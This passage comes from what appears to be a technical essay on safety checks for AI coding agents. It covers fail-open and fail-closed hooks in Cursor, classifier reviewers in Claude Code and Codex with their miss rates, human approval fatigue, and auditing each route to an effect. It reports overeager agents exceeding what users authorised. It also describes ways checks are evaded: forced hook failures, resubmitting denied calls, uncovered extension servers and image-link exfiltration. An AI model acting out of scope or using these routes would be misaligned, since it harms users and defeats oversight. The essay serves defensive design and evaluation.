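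Other users had the opposite problem, with Cursor blocking events their hooks hadn't objected to. A hook can return `null`, JSON's empty value, when it has no objection. Cursor used to treat this as permission, but around version 3.4.17, released in May 2026, it began to treat `null` as invalid and block the event. In *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed*, staff confirmed that this was a bug and suggested returning an empty object instead. The user who reported it described Cursor as unusable until then.

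In July 2026, *Agent Shell hard-locks* described a hook with `failClosed` on that never ran. The part of Cursor that starts hooks was not ready, so Cursor recorded a hook failure and blocked every shell command, while file edits still worked. The user's log for one window contained 163 of these errors. Reloading the window restored the shell, which sometimes also recovered on its own after a few minutes. The user kept `failClosed` on, and staff agreed with that choice. Cursor later fixed the underlying faults, but when `failClosed` is on, it still treats its own failure to start a hook as a denial.

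A failure can also block everything without anyone choosing to fail closed. *Cursor-agent (Windows): imported Claude Code hooks are composed as PowerShell* (August 2026) reported this problem with hooks that Cursor had imported from Claude Code's settings. Cursor wrote the hook command for PowerShell, the standard Windows shell, but under certain conditions ran it in Bash. Bash hit a syntax error and returned exit code 2, which also signals a deliberate denial. Cursor therefore rejected every file edit and shell command, though no hook had evaluated them.

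The agent's run still ended with a success code. The user who reported the problem needed two days to find the cause, because the visible error appeared in a later step that had no changes to commit. A second user saw the same rejections in a planning session that was not meant to change anything. Forum titles listed by Cursor show that people were still discussing the problem in November 2026.

In several of these reports, one signal could mean two things. Empty output could mean that the hook had made no decision or that Cursor had lost its denial, and exit code 2 could mean a denial or a syntax error. A harness can reduce this confusion by requiring an explicit allow that identifies the call it applies to. It should also record "denied" and "check failed" as separate results, so that a fail-closed system can block both while still showing which one occurred.

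A correct failure setting works only if the harness tries to run the check. In *Hooks intermittently non-functional on Windows*, a file write went through despite a hook with `failClosed` set to true, because Cursor had stopped firing hooks.

### Comparing the costs

The choice between failing open and failing closed can be written as a comparison of expected costs. Let *a* be the share of calls that are harmful, *q* the rate at which the check fails on harmful calls, and *f* the rate at which it fails on harmless ones. Let *L* be the loss when a harmful call runs and *C* the cost of stopping a harmless call. Then, per call:

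Expected cost of failing open = *a*·*q*·*L*

Expected cost of failing closed = (1 − *a*)·*f*·*C*

Failing closed is cheaper when *a*·*q*·*L* > (1 − *a*)·*f*·*C*. Solving for the loss gives the break-even point:

*L* = [(1 − *a*) / *a*] · (*f* / *q*) · *C*

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, one of which is harmful. The check returns no verdict on 0.5% of the harmless calls, and each stoppage costs $2 of a developer's time. Failing closed stops about 50 harmless calls and costs about $100. The expected cost of failing open depends on how likely the check is to return no verdict on the harmful call.

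| Failure rate on the harmful call (*q*) | Expected loss from failing open | Break-even loss (*L*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, the same as for harmless calls | 0.005 × *L* | About $20,000 |
| 10% | 0.1 × *L* | About $1,000 |
| 100%, because an attacker can force the failure | *L* | About $100 |

If the check fails at random, failing open is cheaper unless the harmful action would cost more than about $20,000. Many coding agent mistakes, such as deleting files that the developer can restore from version control, cost less than that. If an attacker can force the failure, that threshold falls to about $100, and replacing and investigating a single leaked credential could easily cost more.

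The average failure rate in a log is a poor estimate of *q* because most of the logged calls are harmless. A builder should ask who controls the inputs that can make the check fail. If a web page, a file name or the proposed command can make it fail, *q* could be close to 1 even if the check has failed only a few times in months of ordinary use. Fault-injection tests can find such inputs.

The formula treats each stoppage as a separate event with a fixed cost, which suits brief errors better than long outages. If the policy service is down for an afternoon, the stoppages add up to a lost afternoon for every developer who depends on it. The formula also assumes that nothing else stops the harmful call. If a permission prompt or sandbox would stop half the harmful calls that get past a failed hook, the break-even loss doubles.

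### Precedents in older infrastructure

Network engineers faced the same choice long before AI agents. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (1998), Ptacek and Newsham pointed out that a passive intrusion detection system fails open. It inspects a copy of the network's traffic, so if an attacker exhausts its memory or processor, the traffic keeps flowing uninspected. An attacker can therefore disable the monitor before carrying out the intrusion, which corresponds to the last row of the cost table.

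Kubernetes, a system for running software across a cluster of machines, lets administrators register admission webhooks, web services that check proposed changes to the cluster. A setting called `failurePolicy` controls what happens when a webhook fails. In the beta version of the interface, the default was to ignore the failure and let the change proceed, but the stable version rejects the change by default. Envoy, a network proxy, also denies a request when its external authorisation service fails, unless an operator configures it to allow the request.

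These defaults suit infrastructure where software often retries rejected requests automatically, but they can still cause serious outages. If a Kubernetes webhook is down and its rules cover its own components, the cluster may reject the changes needed to restart it. Administrators avoid this by exempting those components from the check, which by Anderson's reasoning makes them part of the trusted computing base.

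### The case for failing open

GitHub argues that calls should continue after a timeout because a slow or unreachable hook should not silently stop an agent's work, even if administrators installed the hook as company policy. Otherwise, a fault in a central policy service could stop every agent in a company at once, including those doing nothing risky. The August report about Cursor supports GitHub's concern about silent blocking, since the worst part of that failure was a run that reported success after doing nothing. But a harness can block a call and report the failure clearly, so the concern about silence does not by itself justify running the call.

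Another argument is that people switch off a guardrail that keeps interrupting them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes this problem at OpenAI, where Codex users had to approve many routine actions. Some users switched to a mode with no sandbox and no approvals. Others wrote very broad rules, and a sizable minority allowed every command that began with "python". These users were reacting to approval requests, not failed checks, but failed checks that repeatedly block work would probably have a similar effect.

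To include this reaction in the comparison, let *h* be the share of calls that run with the guardrail switched off because of earlier stoppages, and assume for simplicity that a working guardrail catches every harmful call. Failing closed then adds an expected loss of *a*·*h*·*L* from harmful calls made while the guardrail is off. If *h* is as large as *q*, failing closed loses its advantage. In the random-failure example, that happens when users switch the guardrail off for 0.5% of their calls. If an attacker can force the failure, *q* is 1, and users would have to abandon the guardrail almost entirely before failing open became the better choice.

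This is the strongest reason to fail open on random errors. A company can prevent users from switching off the guardrail, as Claude Code and Copilot do for hooks that administrators install. But that doesn't make the stoppages less frequent, and frustrated developers may move to another tool, so it is better to reduce false stoppages where possible.

Failing closed also exposes the agent to denial of service, because someone who can place text in front of it may be able to stop its work by repeatedly crashing the check. If the system failed open, the same person could use the same crash to get a harmful action through. For most coding agents, a stoppage is the less harmful outcome. This could be different for an agent that operates equipment or responds to emergencies, where stopping may itself cause harm.

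### Options between running and blocking

The harness has options besides running or blocking every action. Suppose a policy service goes down while a coding agent is about to read a source file, run the tests and deploy the result. These actions carry different risks, and some can continue safely without the service.

The harness can first retry the check. If failures are random and independent, one retry cuts the failure rate from 0.5% to 0.0025%, or one in 40,000 calls, and the example's 50 false stoppages to an average of 0.25. When an attacker forces the failure, the retry fails too, so failing closed still stops the call. With so few false stoppages, the break-even loss for failing closed after one retry would be about 50 cents instead of $100.

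Failures are often correlated, which makes retries less effective. One hook in the July report failed about 0.4 seconds before Cursor's internal service became available, so a short retry would probably have worked. Most of the other failures came in a burst that lasted minutes. A retry also cannot help when the command's text breaks the reply, as in the report about Cursor 2.5.17. The harness therefore needs a limit on total retry time and a rule for what to do when that time runs out.

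The rule for a missing verdict can depend on the risk of the action. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* states the principle that everyday low-risk actions proceed without friction and higher-risk actions stop for review. Cursor similarly recommends `failClosed` for security-critical hooks on MCP calls, which reach tools on separate servers. The harness has to judge the risk without the check that just failed, but it can use the name of a typed tool or the limits of a sandbox. It should not reinterpret a shell command, because that would repeat the hardest part of the guardrail's job with less information.

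Reviewing only the actions that leave the sandbox can greatly reduce stoppages. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, Trębacz and colleagues show 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed review. If the reviewer failed on 0.5% of those 720, failing closed would stop fewer than four actions, at a cost of about $7 in the earlier example. With random failures, the break-even loss would fall from about $20,000 to about $1,400. The lower figure assumes that the harmful action has to leave the sandbox, but an agent can delete a developer's uncommitted work without leaving the project directory.

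A read-only mode goes further. Until the check recovers, the operating system lets the agent read project files but blocks writes and network access. In the example, the agent could read the source file and plan its next step, but it could not deploy, and the test run might fail if the tests write temporary files. Cursor's cloud agents sometimes start in a read-only environment, where hooks do not run until the agent can write. Reading can still cause harm, because a project may contain passwords or private data that the harness then sends to the model's provider.

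The harness can also ask a person. The prompt should explain that the check failed, because a user who sees an ordinary approval request may assume that the guardrail has already examined the action. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model decides whether to allow tool calls. If telemetry or feature flags were off and Anthropic's server could not check a call, Claude Code used to fall back to a built-in classifier. Since a change on November 6, 2026, it prompts the user or denies the call instead. People who see many prompts may approve them without much thought, and asking works only if somebody is present. For an unattended agent, the harness should treat "ask" as "deny", as Copilot's cloud version does.

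If the check keeps returning no verdict, stopping the session is often better than blocking calls one by one, because a blocked agent may keep trying other routes to the same result. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. A builder could set a similar limit for missing verdicts and end the run with an error code, so that an automated system does not record it as a success.

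The agent also needs to know why a call did not run. After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. After a timeout, the action still does not run, but Codex tells the agent that the timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. The agent can then wait or report the fault instead of abandoning a legitimate task.

Users need a limited way to continue during a long outage, or they may switch the guardrail off completely. Codex lets a user approve one denied action for a single retry, which is much narrower than turning off review. But the retry goes through the same reviewer, so it cannot help when the reviewer is down. An emergency override has to work without the failed component. It should cover one exact action, expire quickly and leave a record that the action ran without an automatic check.

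## Leaving the verdict to a model or a person

Some tool calls are harmful only in context. The same force-push command, which overwrites a branch's shared history, may be what a developer asked for or may destroy a colleague's work. Many agent products therefore send such calls to the user or to a second language model, called a classifier or reviewer. Either can compare the action with the request, but may also return a clear "allow" for a harmful action, which a fail-closed setting does not catch.

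### Wrong verdicts and missing verdicts

The earlier comparison of failure defaults left out wrong verdicts. To add them, let *m* be the share of harmful calls that the check allows when it does return a verdict. With *a* (the harmful share of calls), *q* (the check's failure rate on them) and *L* (the loss when one runs) as before, the expected loss per call is:

Failing open = *a*·[*q* + (1 − *q*)·*m*]·*L*

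Failing closed = *a*·(1 − *q*)·*m*·*L*

Suppose *q* is 0.5% and *m* is 17%, a rate that Anthropic has reported for its classifier. A harmful call then runs 17.4% of the time if the harness fails open and 16.9% of the time if it fails closed. When failures are random, the choice of default changes the expected loss by only about 3%, and a better classifier would help far more. If an attacker can force the failure, *q* is 1, so every harmful call runs if the harness fails open and none run if it fails closed.

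### How auto mode reaches a verdict

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes the original design, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* documents later changes. Auto mode has been the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions since version 2.1.283.

Suppose a user asks the agent to clean up old branches, and it proposes a command that deletes several branches from the remote repository.

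1. Claude Code applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules, setting aside allow rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code. No rule matches this command.
2. It allows read-only actions and most file edits inside the project without consulting the classifier. The deletion is neither, so it goes to the classifier, as do most shell commands and web requests.
3. The classifier's first stage answers with a single token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking. After a "no", the command runs.
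4. After a "yes", a second stage receives the same input with a different final instruction, which asks it to reason before deciding. Anthropic gives this deletion as a case the classifier should block, since it is irreversible and the user may have meant only local branches.
5. Claude Code returns the denial to the agent and tells it to find a safer path instead of working around the block.

Most calls end at the first stage, so Anthropic pays for reasoning only on the calls that look suspicious.

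The classifier works from rules written in ordinary prose. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* sorts them into hard denials, which nothing in the conversation can override, and soft denials, which an exception or an explicit request from the user can override. A general request such as "clean up the repo" does not count as an explicit request to force-push, but "force-push this branch" does.

Anthropic limits the classifier's input to the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, except read-only lookups. Claude Code removes the agent's own prose because the agent could use it to persuade the classifier that the user had implicitly approved an action. It also removes tool outputs, where injected instructions usually arrive. A separate probe scans those outputs and adds a warning for the agent if they look like an attempt to hijack it.

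This filtering can remove evidence the classifier needs. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job by number, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent got the number from a query or made it up. Before settling on this input, Anthropic tried adding the agent's prose and the tool outputs, but this made performance worse on a test set of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. Showing only the tool calls gave the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly requested. Anthropic has since restored a few facts. For example, before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs `git status` itself and passes what it finds to the classifier.

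After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user about the next action. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive denials. In the March design, reaching either limit ended an unattended run. According to Anthropic's later documentation, the blocked action still does not run, but the agent keeps working, so the limit no longer stops an unattended agent from trying one approach after another.

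### Anthropic's error rates

In March, Anthropic published results for the first stage alone and for both stages together. The harmless calls came from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code, and the overeager actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data theft attempts missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
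|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000 calls, which makes the feature tolerable. It also lets through about 11% of the overeager actions the first stage caught.

The 17% figure rests on very few cases. It corresponds to about nine misses in 52. With *p* = 9/52, *n* = 52 and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate:

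[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*·√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The interval for the miss rate runs from 9.4% to 29.7%, so the classifier might miss anywhere from about one such action in eleven to nearly one in three. The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for overeager actions that no employee noticed, which could also be harder for a classifier to detect.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

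### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's Auto-review checks fewer actions but reads more context about each. Codex consults it only when the agent asks to leave the sandbox, for example to make a blocked network connection or edit files outside the permitted directories. According to OpenAI, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks. It could therefore find out where a job number came from, but doing so could mean reading text that an attacker wrote.

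Trębacz and colleagues published these results in April 2026, when the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 with low reasoning effort:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Boundary-crossing requests from internal use | 99.1% approved |
| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% denied |
| Synthetic prompt injections that ran remote code, exposed secrets or uploaded data | 99.3% denied |
| Prompt injections of all types, including deletion and data tampering | 90.2% denied |
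| MonitoringBench [Hard], a test on whole agent runs | At least one action denied in 96.1% of runs |

The approval rate comes from requests that users had already approved, so it implies that Auto-review would block about 0.9% of what people allow. That is close to a false-positive rate only if people approve the right things. Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions, compared with 17% for Anthropic's reviewer, but these rates can't be used to rank the products because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's came from real sessions. OpenAI's researchers also considered many of the missed deletions and tampering cases minor.

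Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. After a denial, the agent found an acceptable alternative more than half the time. Trębacz and colleagues reported that testers had misled the reviewer into approving commands. The researchers do not expect such systems to provide deterministic guarantees. A model that deliberately hides its purpose could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox.

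### Tests by outsiders

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the first independent evaluation of auto mode. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts for operations work such as restarting services and cleaning up branches. Each prompt makes the user's goal clear but leaves the permitted targets, the possible extent of the damage or the level of risk unclear. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 160 of them reached the classifier. Of these, the classifier missed 70.3% of the harmful actions and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The other 93 were file edits inside the project, which skip the classifier by design. Including those edits, the miss rate was 81.0%.

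In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and on a third product, Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). They set up Codex to review state-changing commands even inside the sandbox. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), and Codex's reviewer missed 78 of 84 (93%). The totals differ because each reviewer judged its own agent's actions, and Codex's agent went out of scope more often.

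The verdicts depended little on whether an action was authorised. Claude Code blocked 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the authorised ones, while Codex blocked 7% and 10% respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Verdicts also changed from one run to the next. When Yang and colleagues sent the same 24 actions to Claude Code's classifier again, it missed 13, 10 or 16 of them, depending on the run. An agent that repeats a blocked action may get a different verdict. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, an agent would get the action approved within three attempts 43% of the time, before the limit on consecutive denials took effect. The real figure is probably lower because repeated attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, but a harness should never resubmit a denied call to try to get a different verdict.

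A classifier can also miss harm when a command's text contains no sign of danger. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna as a substitute classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent. On SABER, a set of 682 development tasks with a built-in hazard, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% for the same agent model without any approval step. On 102 tasks in which the harmful code was inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode and 71.6% without approval. Each of these tasks had a harmless twin with the same request and the same command. The classifier cannot tell the two apart if the agent never opens the tool's files, or if the classifier does not receive what the agent read.

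Auto mode did much better against prompt injection. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic commissioned an outside tester, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. Most of this gap comes from the agents, not the reviewers. With permission checks off, the average attack success rate was 0.09% against the Claude models, compared with 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would have worked, while auto mode had very few to stop.

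Seventy-two scenarios are also a small sample. If all ten repeats of a scenario tend to have the same outcome, zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Willison (2026), in a personal blog post, welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions for the same programme of tests. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about the environment, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In the part of the retest that used attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but failed to catch about 2% of those the old one had caught.

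### Why the rates differ

The published miss rates for auto mode range from 5.7% to 81.0%, mostly because the tests differ in what they count as harmful. In one AmPermBench task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the request does not mention ownership. Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions in their study broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool output.

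They then added one sentence to each request that stated its scope, and submitted the same actions again:

| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Authorised actions blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which a stricter threshold cannot achieve. When the agents reran the complete tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. These are best-case figures, because Yang and colleagues derived the added sentences from the answer key. A real user would forget some restrictions and misstate others.

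Approving an action that breaks an unstated rule may not be a reviewer error. A colleague given the same request might also delete the wrong files, though a careful one would ask whose they were. The false-positive rates may also overstate reviewer error. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a later benchmark of action review, points out that the AmPermBench scenarios are deliberately ambiguous, so holding back an action that turns out to be safe may be the defensible choice.

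Each of the other tests is easier in some way. Synthetic data theft sends something sensitive to an outside address, which is often visible in the command. A person had already recognised Anthropic's 52 overeager actions as a problem. Wu and colleagues measured the share of tasks that ended in harm, which also depends on how often the agent proposes something harmful. A buyer who sees a miss rate should therefore ask who labelled the actions, whether the request contained the rule those actions broke, and whether the reviewer had the information to notice the violation.

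Stating the rule does not guarantee that the reviewer enforces it. When the scope was stated, Codex's reviewer rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 of these that it also rated as high risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated as medium risk, nearly always giving the reason that the effect was small or reversible. Ordinary code can combine the two ratings more strictly, for instance by denying any action with a low authorisation rating, whatever its risk.

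### Readable verdicts and correct verdicts

The harness may be unable to read a model's verdict, for example because the model wraps it in an explanation or breaks the JSON format. Builders can prevent this with constrained decoding, which restricts the model at each step to tokens that fit a fixed format. This makes the verdict readable, but it doesn't help the model decide whether an action is permitted.

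In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured unusable replies separately from wrong decisions. Their benchmark presents each operation, such as a refund, in four contexts. The evidence authorises the operation in only two of them, so a reviewer that always allows or always denies gets half the cases wrong. On 160 test cases, they asked two sizes of the model Qwen3.5 to give a decision along with the policy requirements and supporting evidence. The smaller model's reply was unusable in 117 to 124 cases, depending on the run, and the larger model's in 48 to 50. Constrained decoding made every reply usable in all six runs, but some decisions were still wrong. The smaller model allowed up to six of the 80 forbidden operations, and the larger one denied five or six of the 80 authorised ones.

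In an earlier run with the smaller model, neither the version with constrained decoding nor the one without it let a forbidden operation through, so both would have scored the same on a test that counted only prevented harm. But the version with constrained decoding completed 71 of the 80 lawful operations, and the version without it completed 10. The version without it also correctly denied only 22 of the 80 forbidden operations. The other 58 failed to run because the harness could not read the model's reply and failed closed.

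Yang and colleagues found the same effect in a real product. They replaced Claude Code's classifier with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, and its misses fell from 10 of 24 to one. But the new model had refused to answer all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Constrained decoding can also hide uncertainty. If the format permits only "allow" and "deny", a model has to pick one even when it lacks the necessary information. A third value for "cannot tell" lets the harness apply its failure rule to these cases. Adding a second reviewer is a less reliable remedy. In another test by Jing and colleagues, doing so removed the only wrong approval among 1,215 requests, but the second reviewer also rejected 171 lawful requests that the first had allowed.

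### How people review commands

The traditional alternative to a classifier is a prompt that asks the user to approve each action. Claude Code users approved 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's March article and 97% according to its August one. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because if one call in 10,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.99%. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they think harder about a plan than about a single command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

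To find out whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

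| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A person who reviewed everything auto mode allowed would have caught six more commands out of 116. Together, the reviewer and auto mode would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone.

About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length. The testers' lower rate after many prompts fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as the number grows. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

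The study has other limits. The testers worked in a test environment and had no code, credentials or colleagues of their own to protect. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic paid for the study and sells the product that did better. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it does not show how many harmless ones either side would have blocked. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

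People do far better when they expect an attack. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 plays of a public browser game in which the player approves or denies an agent's commands against the clock. Players caught about two thirds of the threats. They knew the game was testing whether they could spot threats, and they lost points for mistakes. About 34% of the commands they saw were threats, whereas a developer at work may see hundreds of harmless prompts before a harmful one.

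Some of the players' success in the game came from blocking too much. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked a routine deletion of build output 45% of the time. They missed only 11.7% of plainly destructive commands, but 35.0% of commands that read credentials or other files outside the agent's task.

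The threat players missed most often was a project script with an ordinary name, which they approved 64.7% of the time. The agent's history, displayed just above the prompt, showed what the script did. Three threats of this type had a combined miss rate of 52.5%, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to steal data or run hostile code. A person who reads only the command can therefore approve a threat even when the information needed to catch it is on the screen.

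### What asking a person adds

These results weaken the case for defaulting to "ask" when a check returns no verdict. At the rate in Anthropic's study, people would approve about 86% of the dangerous actions sent to them this way, and about 95% late in a long session.

In the earlier cost example, failing closed stopped about 50 harmless calls and cost about $100. If a prompt costs 20 cents of the user's time, asking saves about $90 compared with failing closed, but a user as inattentive as the average tester lets 86% of the affected harmful calls run. Asking is then cheaper than failing closed if the harmful action would cost less than about $20,800 when failures are random, or about $104 when an attacker can force the failure. The thresholds for letting the action run with no check were about $20,000 and $100. Asking such a user is therefore cheaper than failing closed in almost the same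 cases as failing open is.

A rare prompt might get more attention than the fiftieth in an afternoon. If a harness asks only when its check has failed, and explains this in the prompt, users may respond more like the game's players than like the paid testers. Neither the study nor the game measured this. A builder can measure it by planting harmless test prompts that look dangerous, as Anthropic did, and counting how many users approve them.

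The same problem affects the limit on repeated denials. After auto mode blocks three actions in a row, it passes the next decision to the user, and approving that action turns auto mode back on. In Anthropic's study, testers approved 800 (85%) of the 937 commands that auto mode would have blocked. A user who has just seen several denials has more warning than the testers had, but may also be impatient to get the agent working again.

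In an unattended session, nobody can answer a prompt, so "ask" has to mean "deny". For actions where a mistake would be serious, denying is also better than asking a user who has been approving prompts all day.

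## Covering every route by which the agent can act

A reviewer can judge only the actions that reach it. Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor always be invoked therefore needs an audit separate from any measurement of how well the reviewer decides. The audit starts from the effects a policy should control and traces every way the agent could cause them.

### How to audit the routes

A harness offers the model a list of tools, so builders tend to attach their checks to tools. But a policy such as "never write outside the project" concerns an effect, and several tools can have that effect. The audit therefore begins with effects:

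1. List the effects to control, such as writing outside the project, sending data to an unapproved host or spending money.
2. List every route to each effect. Besides the obvious tool, the routes include shell commands and the programs they start, subagents (further agents that the main agent starts for part of a task), extension servers (separate programs that offer tools, usually through the Model Context Protocol, or MCP), background jobs, scheduled tasks and saved state that a later session loads.
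3. For each route, mark which checks cover it and what information they receive. A check may receive the path of the file about to change, only the text of a command, or nothing.
4. Try a harmless version of the effect by each route. Confirm that the attempt took place and that the check recorded it.
5. Where no check covers a route, remove the route, add a check, or move an existing check to a point that more routes pass through.

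Complete mediation of an effect requires at least one check on every route to it. Let *p*<sub>r</sub> be the share of harmful actions that take route *r*, and *m*<sub>r</sub> the chance that such an action gets past every check on that route. A route without a check has *m*<sub>r</sub> = 1. Then:

Average miss rate = Σ *p*<sub>r</sub>·*m*<sub>r</sub>

Miss rate when an attacker chooses the route = the largest *m*<sub>r</sub>

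Suppose 90% of harmful writes go through the file tool, where the checks miss 1%. Another 9% go through the shell, where the checks miss 5%, and the last 1% go through an extension server that no check covers. The average miss rate is about 2.4%, but an attacker who can steer the agent to the extension server succeeds every time. A perfect check on the file tool would lower the average to just under 1.5% but leave that attacker's success rate at 100%.

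Tests of these routes can easily give misleading results. In experiments on coding agents, Li and colleagues found that one test for leftover web content had passed without testing anything, because the fetch tool had rejected the page and no content had arrived. In another case, a tool printed "deleted" for a command that the harness had blocked. They therefore judged each result by the state of the container, not by what the tools printed.

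It can also be hard to tell a check that never ran from one that ran and failed. In *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, a user of Cursor's command-line agent on Windows reported that the agent could read files despite a deny hook with `failClosed` on. The user concluded that Cursor never started the hook. Staff replied that the hook had run, but that Cursor had put an invisible marker at the start of its JSON input. The script could not parse the input, and its error handling returned "allow". The user's manual test lacked the marker, so it returned the expected denial. If a hook logs every start and verdict, a builder can tell the two problems apart.

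### Two effects worked through

For example, a coding agent might be allowed to write files only inside its project and send data only to approved hosts. Its checks are rules inside its file and fetch tools, a hook that runs before every tool call, and an operating-system sandbox around shell commands and the programs they start. The harness and the extension servers run outside the sandbox. The first matrix shows what each check receives when the agent tries to write a file.

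| Route to a file write | Rule in the file tool | Hook before each tool call | Sandbox around the shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| File tool | Path | Path | Nothing |
| Shell command | Nothing | Command text | The write itself |
| Script that a command starts | Nothing | Text of the starting command | The write itself |
| Subagent's file tool | Path, if the same rules apply | Path, if the hook runs for subagents | Nothing |
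| Extension server | Nothing | Tool name and arguments | Nothing |
| Background job from the shell | Nothing | Text of the starting command | The write itself |
| Scheduled task | Depends on the later session | Depends on the later session | Depends on the later session |

The extension server has the weakest coverage. Only the hook covers it, and the hook can inspect the request but not what the server's code will do with it. The scheduled task needs a separate audit of the session it starts, because that session may load different settings.

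Saved notes, transcripts and permissions belong in the audit, even though any file write they lead to takes one of the routes above. A saved note or transcript can change what a later session proposes, and a saved permission can change which proposals anyone reviews.

The second matrix covers data leaving the machine.

| Route for outgoing data | Rule in the fetch tool | Hook before each tool call | Sandbox around the shell |
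|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch tool | Host | Full address | Nothing |
| Shell command | Nothing | Command text | The connection |
| Extension server | Nothing | Arguments, but not their final destination | Nothing |
| File tool reading a network path | Nothing | Path | Nothing |
| Image link in the agent's reply | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The last two rows are easy to overlook. A file read can send data because looking up a path on a network share may contact another computer. According to Anthropic's permissions documentation, this can send a Windows user's credentials to that computer. Since version 2.1.292, Claude Code has prompted the user before such reads, even when an allow rule or a hook would approve them, except in the mode that bypasses permissions.

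An agent can send data out without a tool call by putting an image link in its reply. The program that displays the reply may fetch the image automatically, which sends any data in the image's address to the server hosting it. Li and colleagues include such links among the ways data can leave an agent. A builder has to control this route in the display program, for example by not loading remote images.

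A rule written for one route can open another. In Claude Code, a fetch rule that allows a named domain also adds it to the sandbox's list of allowed domains, so sandboxed shell commands can reach it. A rule that allows the fetch tool without naming a domain does not change that list.

### Where a check can sit

The matrices suggest moving a check to a point that many routes share. There are five common choices.

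| Place | Routes it covers | Routes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | None reliably, because the model may not follow them | Potentially all |
| A single tool | Calls to that tool | Other tools with the same effect |
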